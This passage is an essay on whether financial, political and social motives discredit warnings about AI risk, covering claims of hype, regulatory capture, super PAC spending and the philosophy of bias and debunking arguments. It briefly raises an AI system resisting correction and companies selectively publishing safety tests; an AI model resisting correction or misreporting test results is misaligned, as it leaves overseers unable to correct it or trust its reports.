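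The computer scientist Andrew Ng lists several of these incentives in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch, the newsletter of his AI education company. He declares his strong support for open-source AI as an interest. He adds that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually argues about what a policy would do rather than about motives.

### Advertising

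Ng says a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors, reasoning that anything able to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Seymour similarly describes the warnings as a sales pitch.

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the AI industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed within hours. On the Monday, Nvidia's shares closed down 3.3% and those of its rival chipmaker AMD fell 4%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 10% in Japan, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026), which draws on CNBC. But Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. Roytburg (2026) explains in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* that investors were starting to separate companies that need endless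 spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it.

One of OpenAI's main backers lost a tenth of its value in a day, which should not have happened if the plan was to raise share prices. Still, its investors were reacting to a proposed slowdown, and an executive can call AI dangerous without proposing to build it more slowly. Anthropic's shares were not yet on the market. When the company went public in November, it was valued at $1.3 trillion, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. Amodei's warnings evidently had not scared investors off, but nobody knows what the company would have been worth if he had said nothing.

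If extinction were good advertising, we would expect executives to mention it to their most important audiences. Yudkowsky and Soares look at Altman's record in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on their book's website. In 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, disinformation and several other concerns, but did not mention that threat. Later the same month he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He seems to have adjusted the message to the audience, so his public statements are a poor guide to what he believes, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

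### Distraction from present harms

In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". The Intercept, a nonprofit news site, published the article two days after Amodei's call. Lennard finds the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious, because they came just as people of different political views were uniting against data centres and other harms AI already causes. She sets aside what the executives believe. Her charge is mostly about the effect of their warnings, so it could be true even if they are all sincere.

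*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested individuals for such distraction in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The experiments recruited 10,800 people, mostly in the United States and some in Britain. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times so that the items would differ in content but not in tone. Everyone then rated various outcomes of AI.

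In the first and third experiments, people who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less worried about present harms, and in the first experiment they rated AI as more capable of causing those too. Only the second experiment gave the distraction charge any real support. Its readers of the existential items rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance once the researchers had corrected for the number of comparisons. The third experiment, the largest with 4,800 participants, found no such drop. Participants thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

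These results count against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. But newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, and an experiment on individual readers cannot show how that space and time are used. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes this point and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. Swoboda and colleagues had looked for an effect on institutions and found little evidence of one.

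If the executives hoped to make people forget about data centres, they failed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes public anger over data centres and jobs rising so sharply before the November elections that political groups funded by the AI industry cut their spending on congressional races.

### Rules that shut out competitors

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and of being mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The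 Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

Sacks has since made the charge more specific. In September 2026 he told the companies to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin reports. After Amodei published detailed proposals in November, Sacks objected that audits and similar duties are fixed costs, which large laboratories can absorb and small ones cannot. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report both in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Fixed costs do burden small companies more. A duty that costs $10 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue at a company with sales of $10 billion, and all of it at a company with sales of $10 million.

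People who want regulation also worry about regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published by the left-leaning New Republic, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks, a venture capitalist, has a stake of his own, though that doesn't affect his arithmetic.

Whether Amodei's plan would favour Anthropic depends on which companies the law covers. He wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and wants the government to have the power to block training or releases. If these rules apply only to the few companies with the most advanced models, they bind Anthropic and its closest rivals but not a start-up that adapts a small model. If they reach smaller companies, Sacks's objection is much stronger. Safety advocates have long worried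 about small models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, so there is pressure to extend the rules. Even a narrow law could help Anthropic, because a company that is ahead when everyone slows down is likely to stay ahead.

The warnings have done badly as a strategy for winning favourable laws. By the start of December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, the companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House and Congress had passed nothing. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability. People do pursue strategies that fail, so this can't rule out that the companies wanted favourable laws. But a company interested only in influence would have had good reason to change its message after October. Instead, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of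 Google DeepMind all called for limits again on the same day in November.

### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander answers the charges of hype, distraction and capture in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, and calls all three "clearly false". He published the essay in his own newsletter and co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is one of the people whose motives are in dispute.

His first argument is that people outside the companies are just as worried as people inside. Besides the 2024 survey of AI researchers, he cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Both began warning the public in 2023. Alexander says neither is affiliated with a major AI company, which is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google until he resigned that year. Bengio fits the argument better. LeCun, who isn't worried,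 runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Alexander's second argument is that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with the danger of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he worked mainly on safety and hoped AI organisations could learn to cooperate. The same year he hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, who proposed that OpenAI build a coalition of laboratories, which would eventually work with an international body to prevent an arms race. Hedley recalls that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how the company could raise more money.

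This is strong evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger to sell a product or win a law, since he was planning neither in 2013. It is weaker evidence about why he still believes in it. Ng argues that people feel obliged to stay consistent with positions they have taken publicly, and that pressure is probably strong for someone who has warned of catastrophe for 13 years.

Some employees have also given up or risked money to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit that works on alignment. If greed were behind the warnings, we would expect these people to have stayed, whether or not they kept warning. But resignations are a selected sample, because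 the public seldom hears about worried employees who stay to keep their shares.

Companies can lose out by giving warnings too. In September, Legum (2026) called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, an article in his newsletter Oligarch Watch, and saw no real sign that Anthropic was holding back. By the end of November, Amodei said that the company had postponed releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These delays are a small sacrifice, and the evidence for them is Amodei's own account.

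Alexander's reply does not address a subtler motive. Someone who sincerely believes that AI is dangerous can use that belief to justify building it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes the reasoning in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026): powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it before the bad guys do. A warning from 2013 does not answer this charge, because the reasoning starts from a sincere fear.

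Buterin was answering Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026), which opposes the view that worried employees must quit and worried companies must stop unilaterally. Alexander prefers a global pause. If the world cannot agree on one, he wants careful companies to get as far ahead as possible, then stop and spend their lead on safety research, releasing a superintelligence only at the last moment before reckless rivals catch up. Buterin thinks this is, in practice, the same as openly racing for dominance. Outsiders could tell the two plans apart by whether the leading companies ever stop and spend their lead on safety research. If the companies find a new reason to postpone stopping with each new model, convenience will explain the delay better than caution does.

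### Income and status

People who warn about AI are accused of seeking personal gain even when they have no company to promote. The accusation came up when someone reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, on a forum popular with people who worry about AI. One reader thought that people who stand to make enormous amounts of money deserve less of a hearing. Another answered that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that the money would probably stop if they announced that the risk of extinction was tiny. MIRI's defenders replied that AI companies pay skilled staff as much or more, and that Barnett could become a billionaire if Mechanize succeeds.

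Barnett thought it implausible that money had much influence on Yudkowsky's views. He admitted that it was more reasonable to suspect him of this bias, since he stands to make far more, but pointed to hundreds of sceptical comments and posts he had written from 2023 onward, before he planned to start a company. In his own defence, Yudkowsky said he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency, partly meant to leave him free to change his mind, and that he had already changed MIRI's public mission twice.

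Anyone who accepts Alexander's argument from Amodei's early warnings should give Barnett's early scepticism the same kind of credit, though Amodei's record goes back further. How much of a person's income depends on holding a particular opinion also matters more than the size of that income. A founder of Mechanize who came to believe that automating the economy would kill everyone could hardly stay at the company, and might give up a fortune. Yudkowsky would risk his salary by changing his mind, and readers disagreed about how easily he could earn as much elsewhere. Both sides therefore have money to lose by changing their minds, but the founders have more.

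Approval may be a stronger motive than money. Ng has seen people begin with mild statements about AI's dangers, receive attention and praise, and grow more alarmist. He gives no data, and the same thing could happen to a sceptic with a large audience. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety*, a LessWrong post by someone who knows the field from inside, gives a more specific example. A safety researcher had become fairly sure that the alignment problem would be solved without special effort. When he told people so, they asked whether he was really more than 99% sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1%.

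They had a point, since a 1% chance of extinction would be worth a lot of work. But the writer thinks people should take notice when their top priority may have become a hundred times less important, and worries that the social circle around AI risk makes it harder for them to change their minds. One anecdote can't show how common this social pressure is. Alexander's examples of resignations don't rule it out, though, because someone who leaves an AI company in protest gives up shares but may gain admirers.

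The reply also leaves out selection. People tend to join AI safety organisations because they are already worried, so their agreement adds little to the case for worry, whatever their motives. The survey and Bengio support Alexander's case better than the staff of safety groups do.

### A taste for apocalypse

The last charge is that the warnings appeal to people for much the same reasons as doomsday prophecies. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about public discussion of risk, quotes critics in the Washington Post who said that claims about AI and extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Lennard calls the warnings "millenarian", a term for belief in a coming end that will transform everything, and notes that the story ends in either total destruction or salvation.

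Yudkowsky's history partly fits this description. He first set out to build advanced AI as fast as possible, and in 2001 he realised that making it safe might be a separate problem. In the early 2020s he concluded that the technical work would not be finished in time. He changed his mind twice about the outcome, so his view was not a fixed prophecy. But he kept believing that superintelligence would decide humanity's fate, and a critic could say that this belief held the religious appeal.

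The charge of longing for the apocalypse is a poor fit for other people who warn about AI. Many of the researchers who worry about extinction put its chance at around 5% or 10%, and someone who wanted the apocalypse would be unlikely to give such low odds. According to Alexander, Bengio said he regretted his life's work, which is an unpleasant conclusion to reach after decades in a field. The charge would be more plausible against someone who is nearly certain of doom and treats every piece of good news as irrelevant.

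### Money on both sides

Each side also accuses the other of buying its support. Much of the money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Sledge used federal election records to trace the two largest AI networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | August 2025 | Months later, to counter Leading the Future |
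| Donors | OpenAI's president and investors in OpenAI | Amodei, who gave $1 million, and others |
| Aim | Fewer restrictions on AI | Tighter regulation than its rival wants |

Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that none of it go toward elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, in a New York Democratic primary. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the groups backed by figures from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promoted them.

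Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) gives a larger figure of more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to political groups before the midterms. That total includes Anthropic's money, so it is not the sum spent against regulation. Campaign Legal Center wants to limit money in politics generally and objects to the companies' influence whichever rules they favour.

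Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported in November lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but it had campaigned on the other side, and candidates lose for many reasons.

Philanthropists pay for much of the work on AI safety. The largest funder has long been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna. These grants are hard to compare with the super PACs' budgets because they cover many years and pay largely for research and training. But they make a small field dependent on the judgment of very few people, which Alexander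 does not address in his reply.

Dependence on a funder may make people less alarmist. Some veterans of the field complain that its main funder would no longer support most of the people who founded it, including Yudkowsky. *What just happened?*, an insider's criticism of the AI safety community, describes a long reluctance to criticise the companies building advanced AI. If that is right, pressures inside the field have sometimes encouraged people to soften their warnings, at least about particular companies.

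The people exposing this money have interests of their own too. Johnston, who investigated the campaign against people who warn about AI, founded the Midas Project, which campaigns for AI companies to be more accountable. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts on Twitter and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling safety advocates a "doomer cult". All nine increased sharply after Coxon's resignation, and much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz and industry political groups, including Leading the Future. But Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known links to the industry, a few of them on the left. He had searched for accounts that attacked safety advocates, so we can't tell from his figures whether the advocates' own campaign was any less organised.

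Sledge's article appeared in The Intercept, which had also published Lennard's attack on the executives' warnings. The words "Everyone Hates AI" in its headline suggest a slant against AI, but anyone who distrusts the article can look up the donations in the federal records. Johnston sorted posts into lines of attack, which took far more judgment, and a sceptical reader would have to repeat the sorting to check it.

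## Does a motive behind a belief count against it?

People on both sides of the dispute over AI have something to gain from their views. This hardly matters when readers can check a claim themselves, as they can with the political donations that Sledge traced. But it makes sense to ask what the speaker stands to gain when readers have to take a claim on trust.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. An investor may believe AI is safe only because they own shares in AI companies, but AI may still be safe. The founders of Mechanize could become very rich, but their argument that AI training is more predictable than evolution would be exactly as good if someone with no money in AI had written it.

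The writer C. S. Lewis named a common form of this mistake "Bulverism." In his story, which Worldview Bulletin reprints, five-year-old Ezekiel Bulver hears his father argue, correctly, that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," which has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Bulver learns from this that he never needs to refute his opponents, because he can assume they are wrong and explain what caused their error.

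Lewis recommends checking whether a belief is correct before asking what motivated it. Suppose someone has done their accounts and thinks they have plenty of money in the bank. In a passage quoted by Futility Closet (2023), Lewis says the only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to work through the sum yourself. If the sum is wrong, it then makes sense to ask what led the person astray.

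Later in the essay, Lewis adds that every belief has causes, and that some of these causes are also reasons (quoted by a reader beneath A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up*, 2017). In *You just believe that because* (2010), the philosopher Roger White gives the example of believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies the belief. A belief can have some causes that are reasons and others that are not. An AI researcher may think AI is safe partly because of their stock options and partly because they have studied the question well, and the stock options do not invalidate the reasons they found by studying it.

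### When readers cannot do the sum

Lewis's advice assumes that the reader can work through the sum, but often nobody outside a company can. Amodei says that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Outsiders cannot inspect the training schedule, so they have only his testimony. They have to ask whether he would say this even if it were false, and his interest in seeming careful is relevant to the answer.

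Most arguments contain some testimony. If a company argues that its model is safe because the model passed every internal test, readers can judge whether passing those tests would show that it is safe, but they have to take the company's word for the results. Readers without technical training have to take even more on trust, so the author's motives matter more to them.

Evidence selected by an interested party falls between argument and testimony. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a sensible juror may discount an expert witness because a lawyer chose that expert, even if the juror has no reason to think the expert is biased. The expert may be honest and the reasoning sound, but the lawyer would not have called an expert who disagreed.

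An AI company can do the same with test results. Suppose a safe system passes any given test 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 50% of the time. If a company runs five tests and reports five passes, that is good evidence of safety, because a safe system would pass all five 59% of the time and a dangerous one only 3% of the time. But suppose the company had planned to run 20 tests and publish only five passes. A dangerous system would pass at least five of the 20 more than 99% of the time. The published results would all be true, and a sceptic who repeated those five tests might get the same results, but they would be almost no evidence of whether the system was dangerous.

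Besides checking each piece of selected evidence, readers therefore need to know how many tests the company ran and who decided which to publish.

### How much an interested party's word is worth

To work out how far to discount testimony, a reader can ask how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were true and how often if it were false. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 200 (20%) are dangerous. Each system's developer knows more about it than outsiders do, and calls it either safe or dangerous. Developers call 95% of the safe systems safe, but they also call 70% of the dangerous ones safe, because reassurance is good for sales.

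The developers therefore say "safe" about 760 safe systems and 140 dangerous ones. About 16% of these 900 systems are dangerous, so hearing "safe" should lower a reader's estimate of the danger only from 20% to 16%. The developers warn about the other 60 dangerous systems and the other 40 safe ones, so a warning should raise the estimate to 60%.

Now suppose that warnings are also profitable (which is disputed), perhaps because they make a product sound powerful. Developers warn about 20% of the safe systems instead of 5%, so they issue 160 warnings about safe systems and 60 about dangerous ones. A warning then raises the estimated chance that a system is dangerous to only about 27%. The table also includes a developer with no motive, who is right 95% of the time whether a system is dangerous or safe.

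| Developer's motive | Says "safe" if the system is safe | Says "safe" if it is dangerous | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 5% | 1% | 83% |
| Reassurance pays | 95% | 70% | 16% | 60% |
| Reassurance and warnings both pay | 80% | 70% | 18% | 27% |

How much a motive counts against a developer's statement depends on how it changes what the developer would say if the system were safe and if it were dangerous. A developer with a motive to reassure will call most dangerous systems safe too, so its assurance is almost no evidence of safety. The same motive weakens a warning much less. Knowing only that a developer has a financial interest is therefore not enough to tell which of its statements to discount, or by how much.

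In the table, a warning from a developer who profits from reassurance is weaker evidence than one from a developer with no motive (60% against 83%), although people often think admissions against interest are especially credible. The reluctant developer stays silent about most of the dangerous systems but raises as many false alarms as the neutral one. If it checked carefully enough before harming its own sales that it warned about only 1% of the safe systems, its warning would raise the estimate to 88%. An admission against interest is therefore better evidence than a neutral report only if the speaker's reluctance prevents false admissions much more than true ones. That is plausible for a company announcing a fault in its own product, but less so for one announcing that the technology its whole industry is building may be dangerous.

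Treating a biased reassurance as a sign of danger is also a mistake. If developers called every system safe, readers would learn nothing from the word and should stay at 20%. "Safe" should raise their estimate of the danger only if developers said it more often about dangerous systems than about safe ones. This could happen if a company made public reassurances only after something had gone wrong.

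Agreement is also weaker evidence when the people who agree share a motive. Suppose ten employees of one developer vouch for its system, and each had a 95% chance of vouching for a safe system and a 70% chance of vouching for a dangerous one. If they decided independently, their agreement would lower the estimated probability that the system is dangerous from 20% to about 1%. But if the same pressure acts on all of them, so that they always all vouch or all refuse, the estimate falls only to 16%, the same as if one employee had vouched.

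Nobody knows the real percentages for AI companies. But anyone who wants to dismiss Amodei's warnings or Sacks's reassurances because of a motive should be willing to guess roughly how often the person would say this if it were true, and how often if it were false. If the guesses are far apart, the statement is good evidence despite the motive.

### Debunking arguments

Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for an argument that a belief, possibly one's own, is unjustified because of how someone came to hold it. The conclusion is that the person should be less confident, not that the belief is false, so this is not the genetic fallacy.

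The standard example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, mostly because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. He later noticed that people who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that depend on facts about the world. People who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen suspected that he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is no reason to think the distinction is sound. A researcher who chose a job at an AI company over one at a safety organisation could similarly worry that this choice explains their views on extinction.

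The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought such worries were misplaced, because if Cohen's reasons are good, he was lucky that his education led him to them. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, answers with a thought experiment. You take part in a study, read some data on whether pets help chronically ill elderly people, and find it so convincing that you buy your grandmother a puppy. Then the experimenters email to say that they showed half the participants hidden images, which made all of them misread the data and reach the conclusion the images suggested. The experimenters cannot tell you which group you were in.

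It would be absurd to reply, "Pets do help, and I believe that they do, so how lucky that I wasn't in the group they manipulated!" Yet one of the experimenters, who has looked at the same data, could reasonably say much the same thing. Someone might have manipulated the experimenter too, but that is only a possibility, whereas you have been told that the chance is about one in two. (It should probably be higher. If only half of the other group found the data convincing, then two thirds of the people who ended up convinced had seen the hidden images.)

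Vavova draws from this the general principle that people should become less sure of a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken about it. To judge this independently, they must set aside the belief and the arguments that led them to it. So an employee of an AI company who worries that their salary has influenced them can't settle the matter by rereading the company's case for safety and finding it convincing again.

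The principle does not always require people to change their minds. Suppose Cohen had learned that students tend to absorb the opinions of charismatic teachers, that the leading philosopher at Harvard was charismatic and that his own teachers at Oxford were dull. He would then have had a reason, independent of the disputed distinction, to think the Harvard students were more likely to be wrong. But if he had thought the two universities were equally likely to mislead their students, he should have lost some confidence in his view.

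To correct for an influence, people also need to know which way it pushed them. A salary from an AI company probably pushes an employee towards thinking AI is safe, so they should move a little towards concern. The direction is harder to judge for Amodei, because he might gain from both alarming and reassuring the public.

### If motives discredit anyone, do they discredit everyone?

It is easy to find a motive for almost any opinion. In Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019), Scott Alexander notes that people could accuse him of conservative bias because he is a well-off straight white man, or of liberal bias because he is an atheist Jewish psychiatrist who lives near San Francisco. Some supposed biases also only restate the opinion. If someone says that people want to regulate technology companies because of "anti-tech populism", this may only repeat that they want regulation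 without explaining why. People who dislike an opinion will find such explanations more convincing than people who share it do.

If every belief with an irrelevant influence behind it were unjustified, people would be justified in believing very little. White suspects that debunking arguments require people to have independent grounds for trusting their own reasoning, a requirement that would have the same result. Nobody can provide such grounds for all of their reasoning at once, so White concludes that people must sometimes be entitled to trust it without them. He also argues that Cohen is really troubled by the disagreement of equally capable philosophers, not by where his belief came from.

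Vavova replies that the principle White attacks is too demanding. Her own principle requires people to lose confidence only when they have positive evidence of a mistake, and nobody has such evidence about everything they believe. She also thinks an influence on people's beliefs can be worrying even when nobody disagrees. If a dictator had brainwashed everyone into the same opinion, they would all have reason to doubt it once they found out.

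This reply works for most everyday beliefs, but it is less reassuring for many people in the dispute over AI, who have more than a bare possibility of bias to worry about. They have a large stake in one answer, and a much smaller stake led students in Babcock and colleagues' bargaining experiment to misjudge a lawsuit. People also need not all lose the same amount of confidence, because someone whose job would disappear if they changed their mind has more reason for self-doubt than someone who would only be embarrassed.

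Alexander suggests three cases in which it is fair to raise a possible bias in public: when the information would surprise people (for example, that the company selling a drug also ran the study showing it works), when someone has measured the bias, and when readers can use a less biased source instead. The third condition often holds for claims about a particular AI system, since an outside evaluator can test the system. It rarely holds for the question of human extinction, because almost everyone who knows the subject well has already taken a side.

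Even if motives were reason to distrust everyone in the debate, readers could still evaluate the arguments. A reader who trusted neither Amodei nor Sacks, for example, could ask whether people would be able to regain control of an AI system that resisted correction. Examining the arguments directly would take more work than relying on either man's reputation.

### What it takes to call an opponent biased

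Ballantyne examines four lines of reasoning that might justify someone in discounting an opponent's testimony as biased. The crudest, which is also Bulver's method, is to reason that I am right, so my opponent is wrong, and since my opponent is clever and well informed, bias must explain the error. Anyone can use this argument against anybody, including people who know far more than they do, so it would let them ignore all disagreement.

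A better argument starts from overwhelming evidence. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen calls members of the Flat Earth Society "intellectually perverse" because they have seen the photographs from space and still deny that the earth is round. This argument works when the evidence is conclusive, but no evidence about what a future superintelligence would do is nearly that strong.

People can also point to a specific influence on someone's belief. Suppose you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel at a school music contest, but the man beside you thinks the opposite. Then you find out that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without relying on your own view of the performances, because parents tend to overrate their children. But you would discount it less if he were also a professional music judge trained to avoid favouritism. Ballantyne thinks people seldom look for such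 correcting factors in their opponents. When critics cite an AI executive's shareholding, for example, they should also ask whether the executive has accepted outside audits or made costly decisions that a shareholder would dislike.

This strategy can "explode in our hands", as Ballantyne puts it, if the same influence applies to the person using it. A safety campaigner who says a sceptic's salary depends on AI looking safe may have a salary that depends on AI looking dangerous. Then the accusation, even if correct, would discredit both of them.

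The last argument is that one of us must be biased, and it isn't me. The philosopher Richard Fumerton has defended a similar view. He believes he has more self-knowledge than many other academics and can therefore discount some of their disagreement, though he admits that this risks making him sound like "a bit of a jerk". Ballantyne admires his honesty and thinks most people reason the same way without admitting it. But people are bad at judging whether they are biased.

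### The bias blind spot

People tend to see bias much more readily in others than in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In three surveys reported in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), people rated themselves less prone to various biases than the average American, their classmates in a seminar or fellow travellers at an airport. Most people cannot be less biased than the typical person, so many of the respondents must have been wrong.

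Learning about a bias did little to help people see it in themselves. In a follow-up, Pronin and colleagues asked people who had rated themselves as better than average to read about how a bias could have affected those ratings. The participants insisted that their ratings were accurate and objective. In another study, people explained their own and a peer's performance on a test. They called the peer's self-serving explanations biased but considered their own equally self-serving explanations unbiased.

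Pronin (2007) identifies two main causes besides the general wish to think well of oneself. People look for bias in themselves by examining their own thoughts, although bias mostly operates outside awareness. They also assume that they see the world as it is, so anyone who sees it differently must be biased. Ballantyne illustrates this assumption with an experiment on American and Canadian students. Those who opposed the invasion of Iraq attributed the US president's actions to self-interest more than those who supported it did.

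Pronin and Matthew Kugler tested whether observers would judge other people more fairly if they knew what those people had been thinking. Observers who received detailed reports of those thoughts believed the reports but still rated the other people as more biased than themselves. Professional training doesn't eliminate this tendency either. *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* cites research in which forensic experts saw bias as a problem among other forensic experts but found much less of it in their own judgments.

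Ballantyne compares the blind spot to the effect of high altitude on a pilot. Above about 10,000 feet, lack of oxygen can impair a pilot's reasoning without the pilot noticing. The physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues learned this by sitting in a steel chamber while a pump removed the air. When two of them turned blue and shook, onlookers let air back in, and one of the two wrote an indignant complaint that somebody had turned the tap. Pilots know about this effect, so they should not trust their fuel calculations at high altitude just because the calculations seem right, and they need an oxygen detector.

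Knowing about the blind spot gives people a reason to distrust their feeling of being fair, and so to stop treating that feeling as proof that their opponents are the biased ones. They can't infer from the blind spot whether they are wrong about AI, or in which direction. It also doesn't show that accusations of bias are usually false, although Ballantyne cites experiments in which people expected others to be more biased than they turned out to be.

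### Bias as a departure from a standard

People can't easily avoid these errors by settling who is biased before they decide what they think about AI. Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* (2022) suggests why. Kelly treats bias as a systematic departure from a standard that someone ought to meet. A referee who favours one team departs from the standard of impartiality, and we can detect this because we know from the rules what the calls should have been.

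For AI risk, the standard would be the estimate that the evidence supports, but people disagree about what that estimate is. Someone who thinks the evidence supports a 1% chance of extinction will see everyone who says 20% as erring in the same direction, and those who say 20% will see the people who say 1% as erring in the other. Kelly accepts that people's views about a subject legitimately shape their views about who is biased on it. He even argues that in many disagreements it is rational to regard one's opponents as biased without knowing anything about how they reached their views.

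If that is right, many accusations of bias are sincere and even reasonable, but they add nothing to the case against the views they target. Someone who concludes that Yudkowsky is biased because his estimates seem far too high cannot then use his bias as a further reason to reject those estimates, since that would count the same doubt twice. An accusation adds to the case only if it has evidence that does not depend on who is right about AI, such as Johnston's figures on coordinated posting.

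A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a problem for Kelly's definition of bias. A referee who misunderstands one rule might always penalise the wrong player in a certain kind of collision, for both teams equally. The referee departs systematically from the rules but seems incompetent rather than biased. Similarly, a mistaken theory could explain Pinker's predictions about AI as well as a motive could.

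Kelly also thinks that an unbiased person is generally in a better position to resist doubts about their views than a biased person, even if both give the same defence. He speculates that people who start with accurate views will judge sources better and so learn more from them, while people who start with biased views will choose worse sources. The reviewer replies with the example of a blindfolded man who can always point north but has no evidence that he can. He is reliable, but he has no more reason for confidence than someone who is guessing. Kelly may be right that there is a real difference between the biased and the unbiased person, but it doesn't help either of them work out which one they are.

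### Suspecting one's own motives

Alexander thinks questions about bias are most useful when people ask them about themselves, because they know more about their own history than a stranger does and can look for new information instead of just defending themselves. For example, he suspects he is biased against communism because many of the communists he has met were nasty to him, so he seeks out good books by communists.

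Psychologists often recommend arguing against one's own first judgment, which worked well for the students in Babcock and colleagues' experiment. But Ballantyne cites a warning by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues that the technique can backfire, because trying harder to think of opposing arguments sometimes makes people surer that they were right. People who struggle to think of a tenth objection may conclude that there are few good ones. A short list of serious objections, preferably written by someone who believes them, may therefore work better than a long list of one's own.

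Ballantyne also points to recusal, where judges, editors and heads of department step aside from decisions they have a stake in. A company can do something similar by letting outsiders decide which safety tests to run and which results to publish. People cannot have someone else decide what they believe, but they can ask someone with the opposite stake to check the most important step in their argument.

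The suspicion that a motive has influenced a belief is often too weak to justify giving up the belief but too strong to ignore. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* (2023), calls these grey cases and argues that they give people a reason to do something about the worry, even if they keep the belief in the meantime. For example, a safety researcher at an AI company might suspect that their salary has made them too relaxed about risk. Before the next round of tests, they could list the results that would make them more worried and give the list to a colleague.

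## Why do views on AI progress and regulation come bundled, and is that a bad sign?

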